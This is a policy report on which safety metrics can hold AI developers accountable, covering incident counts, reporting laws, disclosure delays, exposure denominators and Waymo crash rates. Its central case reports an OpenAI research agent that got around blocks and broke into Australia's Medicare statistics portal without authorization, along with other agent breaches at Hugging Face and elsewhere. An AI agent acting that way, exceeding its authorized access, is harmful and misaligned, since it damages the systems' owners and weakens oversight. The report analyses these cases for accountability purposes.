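# Choosing verifiable metrics to hold AI developers accountable for safety outcomes

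## What safety metrics measure and who can check them

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train artificial intelligence models and release them as products. Regulators, insurers and the public would like to judge these companies by their safety outcomes, meaning the harm that an AI system causes, contributes to or avoids in the world. They need accountability metrics, which are measured quantities that carry some consequence for the developer, such as bad publicity, a higher insurance premium or a fine. Good metrics are scarce because much of the harm is rare, some of it goes unnoticed, and a fair amount of the rest is recorded only in files that the developer owns.

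*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) introduced to AI policy, in roughly its present form, the question of how people outside a company can check what it says about its own systems. By then more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company's conduct matched them. The paper drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technology, laws and institutions that support safe flight, rather than the maker's publicity about safety. It sought a similar basis for trust in AI.

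"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposes pushing developers toward verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. AI companies' claims vary a great deal in how verifiable they are. A promise to follow a stated protocol for handling data is specific enough for someone to catch the company breaking it. A promise to act in society's interest is too vague to check this way, though it is probably the one most people care about. Different parties also want to check different things. A regulator may want to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's crash, while a rival developer wants to know whether its competitors are cutting corners. A footnote in the paper concedes that "not all important claims admit verification", and this limit causes most of the difficulty with safety metrics.

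### One intrusion, from decision to consequence

An incident in Australia shows where a safety measurement can come from. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later account. OpenAI had decided to run the model without the full set of safeguards it builds into its public products, and to allow live internet access in the research environment. Everything that followed depended on these decisions.

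OpenAI had given the model research questions to practise on, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was working as an agent, meaning it could take actions through software as well as write text. It had trouble finding the figure. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it failed to get non-public data out of a health institute. Then, between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it had run into blocks and found a way around them, according to Information Age's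 *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The harm a model's behaviour causes depends partly on how many people or programs run the model, and for what. Here OpenAI was the only user, though a heavy one, since its later review of training and evaluation covered billions of runs. The harm was small. The agent read internal files and settings, retrieved aggregate statistics and wrote a test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

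The intrusion went undetected for almost eight weeks. Government systems missed it altogether, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised to find out why. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because that breach led the company to review its earlier runs. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August.

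Another 29 days passed before the report came. OpenAI said it had been validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* says the report was an email sent at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Australian public heard about it on 24 September.

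The *government of australia* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records the whole affair as one incident, number 1707, with five reports. Other counts are also defensible, since OpenAI's own list includes four government bodies. At Victoria's health department, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to get past access controls and failed. Marles had earlier called the contacts with these other sites "entirely normal".

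OpenAI has faced no formal penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article says that the intrusion broke no current law. Marles had said in September that the intrusion raised questions about whether it was legal, and no court has considered them. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the government's current plan for a reporting duty and a regulator that can impose penalties, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations behind the plan create no duty yet.

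Someone who wanted to hold a developer to account could take a number at any point along this chain.

| Link | A metric one could take there | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's decision | Share of internal runs with full safeguards | Developer |
| Model's behaviour | Unauthorized actions per thousand test runs | Developer, or outside testers with access to the model |
| Use | Number of runs, tasks or users | Developer |
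| Harm | Systems entered, private records exposed, people hurt | Victims in part, often nobody |
| Detection | Days from event to discovery | Whoever made the discovery |
| Report | Days from discovery to notification | Sender and recipient |
| Published figure | Entries in a public database | Anyone |
| Consequence | Fines, prosecutions, lost contracts | Regulators, courts, customers |

The closer a number is to the harm, the better it usually reflects safety, but the fewer people can check it. This applies to numbers recorded both before and after the harm. Anyone can count the entries in an incident database, but an event is entered only if someone noticed it and reported it. Without the Hugging Face affair, OpenAI might never have looked back, and the database would have no entry for the Medicare portal. Anyone could then have checked the database and confirmed an incorrect count of zero.

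The rule has exceptions. The share of runs with full safeguards is far removed from the harm, yet nobody outside OpenAI could have checked it in June. Outsiders could check more in the Medicare case than in most, because the agent left traces on a computer that its victim controlled. Even there, they could only partly verify some figures. For example, the agency's inbox shows when the 29 days between discovery and notification ended, but their start date depends on OpenAI's own records.

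### Observable, verifiable, accurate

A metric is observable if someone can see it, even if only the developer can. It is verifiable if an outsider, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court, can confirm it without trusting the developer. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any claim on which evidence can bear.) Its accuracy is how closely it follows the safety outcome it stands for. A metric can have any one of these properties without the others.

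Anyone can download a published safety policy, note the date and check whether it contains a promise to test models before release, so it is about as verifiable as anything in the field. But it is a distant measure of harm, since a company can publish an excellent policy and still run a model that breaks into a government server.

A developer's private log of agent misbehaviour is a much more direct measure of harm. OpenAI's records of the June runs are the best evidence of what its agents did, and OpenAI can consult them at will. Outsiders see only a summary, which can change. The email of 10 September to Services Australia said that the company's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open a system. But according to IT-Online, the account that OpenAI published at the end of the month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The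 review may have found more by then, or the two texts may use the word differently, but a reader cannot tell without the log.

The true number of undetected misuses would be the most accurate of these metrics, but nobody observes it. The Medicare intrusion, for example, went undetected from 19 June until an OpenAI reviewer found it sometime in the summer. The developer doesn't know how many other misuses remain undetected, so a regulator can't learn the number even with the legal power to demand documents.

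When nobody can measure an outcome, people measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. A proxy can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. For example, an algorithm used in American health care since at least 2013 scored patients by risk to decide who should get extra help. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) explain the general problem in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*: an algorithm may predict the cost of care without bias, but minority groups with poorer access to care spend less on it, so cost understates how ill they are. An auditor who checked the cost predictions against the bills would have found no errors. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) conclude in *Measuring the right thing* that producing reliable numbers and measuring the right thing are two different problems.

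Safety is hard to measure by proxy because the word covers so many things. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the risk of dying from a particular disease, for which survival rates exist, with mental safety, which is far harder to quantify. Even for physical risks, inferring outcomes from a metric can be guesswork. Shen and colleagues give the example of a set of traffic images on which human labellers disagreed. The rate of disagreement is easy to compute, but nobody can say what it implies for a car whose vision system was trained on those images.

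Brundage and colleagues drew on the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, which engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use to make this step explicit. It separates the claim a company wants others to accept, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose that in July someone had claimed that OpenAI's training runs were doing no harm to Australian government systems. The evidence would have been an absence of alarms. The argument would have been that monitoring catches intrusions, which was false. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and triggered an urgent review by staff. This is a better argument, and an outsider could test it by staging an intrusion, but at present it rests on the company's word.

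### What the public, a regulator and an auditor can each confirm

Verifiable always means verifiable by someone, and what that someone can confirm depends on access.

The public can read what companies and governments publish, count database entries and try out released products. None of that would have exposed the June intrusion, since OpenAI never released the model. The government's inquiry didn't help much either, because it published 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Most of the dates above are public only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister then tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament.

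A regulator with legal powers can do more, because it can demand records, question staff and punish false answers. Australia had no such body for AI in September, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone. But the government had the server, so Services Australia's security team could use penetration testers, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to confirm that the security hole existed. The team then checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI's notice described. This was verification in the strict sense, but only for one machine, and it could not show how many other runs had tried the same thing elsewhere.

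Checking such claims requires access to the company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues proposed giving third-party auditors privileged and secured access to private information, so that a developer could prove a claim without publishing its trade secrets. An auditor at OpenAI could have read the original run logs, sampled the runs that the company had classed as harmless, and quickly resolved the question about the credentials. An auditor can still confirm only what somebody recorded, and the public would have to trust the auditor, which raises separate problems about the auditor's independence and terms of access.

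### Questions for a candidate metric

"A requirement that cannot be checked will not effectively provide protection," Shen and colleagues write. The same is true of a metric, but checkability is only one criterion for choosing one.

- What does it track, and how many steps separate that from the harm? An answer has to name the kind of harm, because a figure for unauthorized intrusions carries no information about, say, the effect of chatbots on distressed users.
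- Who records it? If the answer is only the developer, the figure depends on how hard the developer looks, and OpenAI looked hard at its June runs only after an embarrassment in July.
- Who can confirm it, and with what access? A date in a recipient's inbox needs far less access than a sample of training logs.
- How can a developer game it, that is, improve the number without improving the outcome? Selective disclosure is the cheapest method. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point to greenwashing, in which companies publish the environmental figures that flatter them and keep quiet about the rest. A developer can also define an incident narrowly, or stop searching old logs.
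- What consequence can it carry? A rough number may be good enough for a newspaper, while a fine needs one that survives a challenge in court. The consequence also changes behaviour. A fine for every intrusion that a company finds and reports would have cost OpenAI money for going back through its old runs, and nothing at all if it had left them alone.

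## Counting reported incidents

The simplest accountability metric is a count of incidents. An event has to get through several steps before it enters the count, and the developer controls most of them.

Counting incidents requires first defining them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" for both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They found no agreed definition as of July 2025. China's August 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government, and a count of those reports would measure something very different from a count of break-ins by AI agents.

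Next, someone has to detect the event. The engineer who notices something odd has to escalate it to the lawyers and security staff who decide what it was and whether it meets the threshold in whatever law applies. If they think it does, the company reports it. The authority that receives the report may publish the details, publish only a yearly total, or keep everything confidential.

The Medicare intrusion skipped the legal step, because Australia left the decision to notify with OpenAI.

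### What the number of reports measures

A short formula puts these steps together:

expected reports = exposure × true event rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as agent runs. The true event rate is the share of those opportunities in which an incident happens. The detection rate is the share of incidents that anyone notices, and the reporting rate is the share of noticed incidents that reach the regulator or the public. The reporting rate depends on escalation, the legal decision and the filing. If each of these steps loses 7% of the cases that reach it, only about 80% of noticed incidents become reports.

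Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs in a year, and 2 in every 100,000 end in an incident. The next year, the developer makes its agents safer and improves its monitoring.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 2 | 1 |
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 75% |
| Incidents noticed | 5 | 7.5 |
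| Reporting rate | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reports | 4 | 6 |

Suppose a developer halves the number of incidents its agents cause, from 20 to 10, and triples its detection rate, from 25% to 75%. It would expect to file 50% more reports, so a newspaper that ranked developers by their reports would show it getting worse. A developer that still had 20 incidents but let its detection rate fall from 25% to 5% would expect to file about one report, and would look safer.

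The count gives only the product of the four quantities. If a developer reports 80% of the incidents it notices, four reports could mean that 5 incidents happened and it noticed all of them, or that 100 happened and it noticed 5%. Outsiders seldom know the exposure, and nobody can calculate the detection rate from a list of detected incidents. The formula also gives only an average. If incidents happen independently, a developer that averages 4 reports a year will file 6 or more in about one year out of five, even if its systems don't change.

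Counting reports also assumes that each one describes a single real incident. Whoever counts has to decide what makes up one incident, and the Medicare affair can count as one or as four. False alarms also raise the count, and a company that reports whenever it is in doubt will have more of them.

### What the law makes developers report

A legal duty can fix the definition and the threshold, so that two companies at least count the same kind of event. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

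- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. An example of such a risk is an unsupervised cyberattack by a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
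- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Medicare intrusion would almost certainly not count as a reportable incident under SB 53. It injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. The law's definition also differs between chapters. Unauthorized access to model weights that only damages property counts in the chapter that protects whistleblowers but not in the chapter on reporting.

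The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, has nearly the same list but doesn't require injury for stolen weights or loss of control. The Medicare agent's break-in might qualify under the bill, since nobody had authorized the agent to enter the server. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer could argue that it kept control of any model it could switch off. One event could therefore raise the federal count but not the Californian one.

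| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Critical safety incidents; weight theft and loss of control only if someone is hurt | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
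| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, postponed in practice | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
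| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control without injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline than California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* adds that a new office within the financial regulator may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting.

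The two European duties are easy to confuse because both concern "serious incidents". The AI Act defines these as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The 2026 amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the law postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will cover almost no systems until the rules apply.

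The Omnibus did not change Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and is the European duty that matters most for frontier developers. Its requirement to report "without undue delay" is hard to turn into a metric, but the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harms, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

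The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its text is changing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill, wants to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

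The rewrite also affects whether the state incident counts continue. The July text would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law among its targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's 19 November outline would let stricter state laws stand. As of 29 November, she had not released a full text. A developer's incidents might end up in one federal count or several overlapping ones.

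None of the American schemes is designed to give the public a count for each company. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but it will contain only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. The FRONTIER bill would require a similar annual report from 2028, and would also let state attorneys general sign up to receive the individual reports. A published total of, say, six incidents in a year would not show whether one company had all six, so it puts no pressure on any particular developer. Regulators can see and act on each company's figures, but outsiders have to trust both the regulator's count and the developers' reports.

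### Time to disclosure

Reporting deadlines suggest another metric, the time a developer takes to disclose an incident. It can be computed from a single case without estimating exposure. Three developers provided cases in 2026.

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days later, and the public learned of it after 97 days. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic therefore disclosed the earliest breach 91 to 120 days after it happened. In September, Google confirmed an episode from a test in May, three to five months earlier.

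These figures aren't directly comparable because they end at different events. The 83 days end with a private email to the victim, while Anthropic's delay ends with a public announcement. Google's ends with a confirmation, which a company can give about something others already know. If a company phones the victim within a day and publishes a careful account three months later, its delay is very good or very poor depending on which of the two dates is used.

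Even with the same endpoint, the total mixes two kinds of failure. For the first 54 of OpenAI's 83 days, the company had not recorded the intrusion, which reflects weak monitoring. For the other 29, it had recorded the intrusion but told nobody in the Australian government. That delay reflects a decision about when to report, which is what reporting deadlines regulate.

Measuring time to disclosure can also penalize companies that search for past incidents, because incidents that nobody finds are left out of the average. Suppose a developer has disclosed three incidents, each 10 days after it happened. It then searches its old logs, finds a fourth and discloses it 83 days after the event. The average delay rises from 10 days to just over 28. Regulators can avoid this by measuring the delay from discovery to notification, but they then need an accurate date of discovery.

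The developer's own files are usually the only evidence of the date of discovery, as in the Medicare case. Outsiders can often check the other dates on the victim's server or in the recipient's inbox.

The laws differ on what counts as discovering an incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts with "discovering" the incident. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), published before the March amendment, described New York's 72-hour period as starting when a company determines that an incident occurred. The FRONTIER bill would start the period earlier, when a developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one occurred.

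The difference would have been large in the Medicare case if these laws had covered it. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, and OpenAI would have missed both. Under a rule that counts from a determination, OpenAI could have argued that the reporting period had barely started because it was still validating the facts. It is also unclear how many days before 12 August a reviewer first saw the evidence.

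The strongest argument against waiting for validation is that developers can report first and correct later. SB 53 lets a company amend its report when it learns more, and the FRONTIER bill's reporting channel must also accept amendments, so a company that uncovers suspicious activity can meet a deadline before it knows everything that happened. This makes reasonable belief a better trigger for a metric than a formal determination, which a company can postpone for as long as it likes. People can still dispute when a company had reasonable belief, but an investigator can compare the claim with what staff knew on a given day.

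SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. IRMI, a publisher of insurance research, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the date of discovery, so a regulator with only these items would also need to see the company's files to tell whether it met the deadline. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would allow the Under Secretary to require more information, which could include when the first alert occurred, when staff escalated it and who decided that the incident was reportable.

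A court or a regulator with investigative powers could compare the developer's reported times of discovery and notification with its security tickets and internal messages. An auditor with access to the same systems could do this before any dispute arose. Employees can also report delays, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell California's attorney general that their employer has broken the act, for example by reporting an incident late. Without such access, only the developer can check the delay between discovery and notification, even when the reported figure is precise.

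### Confidential reporting

A more basic objection to all these metrics is that people will stop reporting incidents if reports lead to punishment. Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting to learn how to prevent future incidents and reporting to hold someone accountable for past ones. They find that systems rarely try to do both, because the two purposes favour opposite designs. For example, a voluntary scheme that sends reports straight to a regulator will get few of them if the regulator responds with fines.

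In the worked example, the company noticed 5 of its 20 incidents and reported 4. If fear of a fine led it to report 20% of the incidents it noticed instead of 80%, it would report only one. The incidents would be just as harmful, and the regulator would know about fewer of them. Bad publicity can have the same effect, so the objection applies to league tables as well as fines.

US aviation has partly solved this problem with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and NASA removes the names. Under its Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally can also avoid the penalty if they file a report within 10 days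 and the FAA has found no violation by them in the previous five years.

Wei and Heim also count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of workers. None of this replaces compulsory reporting. An aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, whether or not anyone has reported it to NASA. Aviation uses separate channels for the two purposes, and Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems too.

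The confidential channel doesn't provide an accountability metric, however. NASA warns against using its reports to infer how often a problem occurs, because filing is voluntary. A rise in reports could mean more danger or more trust in the system. If a regulator ranked airlines by their reports, people would probably stop trusting it. A confidential scheme for AI developers could uncover many more near misses, but regulators would have to give up judging developers by the number of reports.

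The scheme is also less certain to work for AI. An aircraft accident is hard to hide, and many people see the smaller incidents. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. One central system provided most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had filed. Similarly, in a study of one emergency room, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients and their families also found some.

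When several groups can report the same event, no single group controls the reporting rate, and their accounts can be compared. But an AI developer that runs an unreleased model internally may hold the only record of an incident. Its engineers are the nearest equivalent to the pilots and mechanics, so a confidential channel for them seems more useful than a general amnesty for the company. SB 53 provides some of this. It requires large developers to let staff who assess these risks raise serious concerns anonymously inside the company, and it lets members of the public report incidents to the state. Its reporting rules also address part of the objection, because they fine developers for failing to report an incident, and reporting one does not in itself trigger a fine.

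### Public databases and the news

Most official reports are confidential, so outsiders rely on public databases. Wei and Heim name the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (which collects controversies as well as incidents) and the AI Vulnerability Database as the most prominent. Volunteers submit cases, and editors filter them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them.

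These counts are attractive as metrics because anyone can verify them, but a database that depends on the news reflects journalists' choices about what to cover. Editors prefer stories about well-known companies, sympathetic victims and events that seem new, so the tenth case of a chatbot giving bad medical advice may get no coverage. Harm is also less likely to appear if it happens in a country with few reporters on the subject, or is reported in a language that the database's volunteers don't read.

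The reporting rate depends partly on news coverage, which differs from one company to another. Suppose two developers each cause 20 incidents in a year, and reporters cover 40% of those at the famous company but 5% of those at the obscure one. The database then shows eight incidents for the first and one for the second. Changes in coverage also distort trends. If newspapers hire more people to write about AI, the count can rise in a year when the systems became safer, and it can fall when readers lose interest.

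Coverage also depends on disclosure, since journalists can't write about an intrusion that only the developer has recorded. A company that publishes its failures therefore adds more entries to the databases than a competitor that stays silent. The number of articles is an even worse guide to harm. The five reports attached to the Medicare entry measure how much attention the intrusion received, rather than how severe it was.

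Better participation would reduce some of these problems. Wei and Heim point to the Dam Directory, an American database of dam incidents that draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. The AI databases have no comparable support, and most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Their entries often lack the technical detail that engineers would need to prevent a repeat. Wei and Heim also doubt that databases alone can do more to hold companies to account than make the public aware of harm. In eight of the nine safety-critical industries they studied, reporting includes systems other than independent databases.

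A database can still establish a minimum number of incidents. Each entry links to published accounts that a reader can check, so a well-sourced list of eight distinct incidents shows that at least eight happened. A journalist can use that list to contradict a developer who claims to have had none. But the counts don't show that a developer with one entry is safer than a developer with eight.

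## Turning counts into rates

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records showing that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 797 crashes in six months. Nobody can interpret that number without knowing how far the cars drove. A competitor with 80 crashes might be much safer than Waymo, or it might have far fewer cars. Comparing Waymo's count with its own from a year earlier has the same problem, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car is getting safer.

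A rate deals with this by dividing the number of harmful events by exposure. It doesn't fix a count's other weaknesses, since the detection and reporting rates from the reporting formula still affect the result.

### The denominator problem

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Reported harms could double because of a change in any of the four quantities in the reporting formula, and each cause would call for a different policy.

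Most areas of AI have no agreed denominator for calculating rates. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of fake files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage. Hiring software has a clearer unit, the individual hiring decision, but employers don't have to disclose when AI played a part in one. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but the estimate doesn't include the number of hiring decisions.

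He treats medicine as the hardest case and considers three possible denominators:

- **Model inferences.** This counts every output of the AI system, including risk scores that no doctor ever looks at. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of them, and current record systems can't trace a patient's injury back to one output.
- **AI-assisted decisions.** This counts the occasions on which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions today, though better logging could fix that.
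- **Patient encounters.** This counts every encounter in which an AI system is active in any way. Hospitals can estimate it from the data they already have, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment.

The same injuries would produce three very different rates. Santoro adds that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. For example, a rate per inference directs attention to the company that built the model, while a rate per encounter directs attention to the hospital that chose to use it.

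Even with a perfect denominator, a rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision doesn't show that the AI caused them, because some patients would have done badly anyway. Finding out whether it did requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors had no AI. An overall rate can also hide a high rate in one group, so Santoro wants medical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

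### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Developers of AI agents have at least four plausible denominators: runs, tasks, users and hours of activity. The example below compares two imaginary developers over the same year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 18 |
| Runs | 6 million | 3 million |
| Tasks | 3 million | 2 million |
| Users | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Hours of agent activity | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
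| **Incidents per million runs** | **2** | 6 |
| **Incidents per million tasks** | **4** | 9 |
| **Incidents per 100,000 users** | 6 | **3** |
| **Incidents per 100,000 hours** | 4 | **1.2** |

Developer A is three times as safe as B per run, but B is more than three times as safe as A per hour. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because A's average run lasts three minutes while B's lasts half an hour. A sells short jobs to a small number of heavy users.

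The best denominator depends on the harm. An agent can break into a server at any point while it is active, so it makes sense to count intrusions per hour of activity or per action. For the risk that a chatbot might worsen a vulnerable person's condition, a rate per user makes more sense, because one person can send thousands of messages.

Runs are the easiest unit to game. A developer can halve its rate by splitting every run in two, without changing anything its agents do. A rate per run can also make almost any record look good, since a handful of government intrusions across OpenAI's billions of runs is practically zero. A rate per hour makes slower agents look safer because they take longer to do the same work. A regulator could publish two or three rates side by side, but it would need to fix the units beforehand, or each company will pick the one that makes it look best.

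### Driverless cars

Santoro regards driverless cars as the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely disappears, because crashes and miles are both easy to count. Waymo publishes and regularly updates its own rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
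|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over that distance, these rates work out to about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and roughly 1,020 for human drivers. For serious crashes, the totals are about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

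The human benchmark is much harder to calculate than Waymo's own rate. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be nearly useless for judging a company that works in one city.

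Waymo also has to correct for crashes that people never report to the police. It uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the benchmark by almost half. This is the most debatable step, because the estimate is national and may not fit these cities, and it has no simple margin of error. Even without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% below it.

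Mixing up units can distort a comparison more than a poor correction does. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That works out to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles, so comparing them with the crash rate of 1.9 would make a fleet that drives as well as the average human look almost twice as dangerous.

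A fairer objection is that the average human is a low bar. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and critics cited by Infobae argue that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. In response, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers of recent models. The study accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk drivers. Waymo says there isn't enough data on how far sober people drive to calculate a local rate for them.

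The rates also leave things out. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Injury rates don't capture disruptions such as a stalled taxi blocking a street for an hour. Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that overall dashboards can work as public relations that plays down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

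### Who can check the crash rates

Outsiders have partly checked the rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the institute's researchers had to delete hundreds of duplicate records, then about a quarter of the rest, such as those where the automation was off or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes across all companies, of which they kept only the 22% they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

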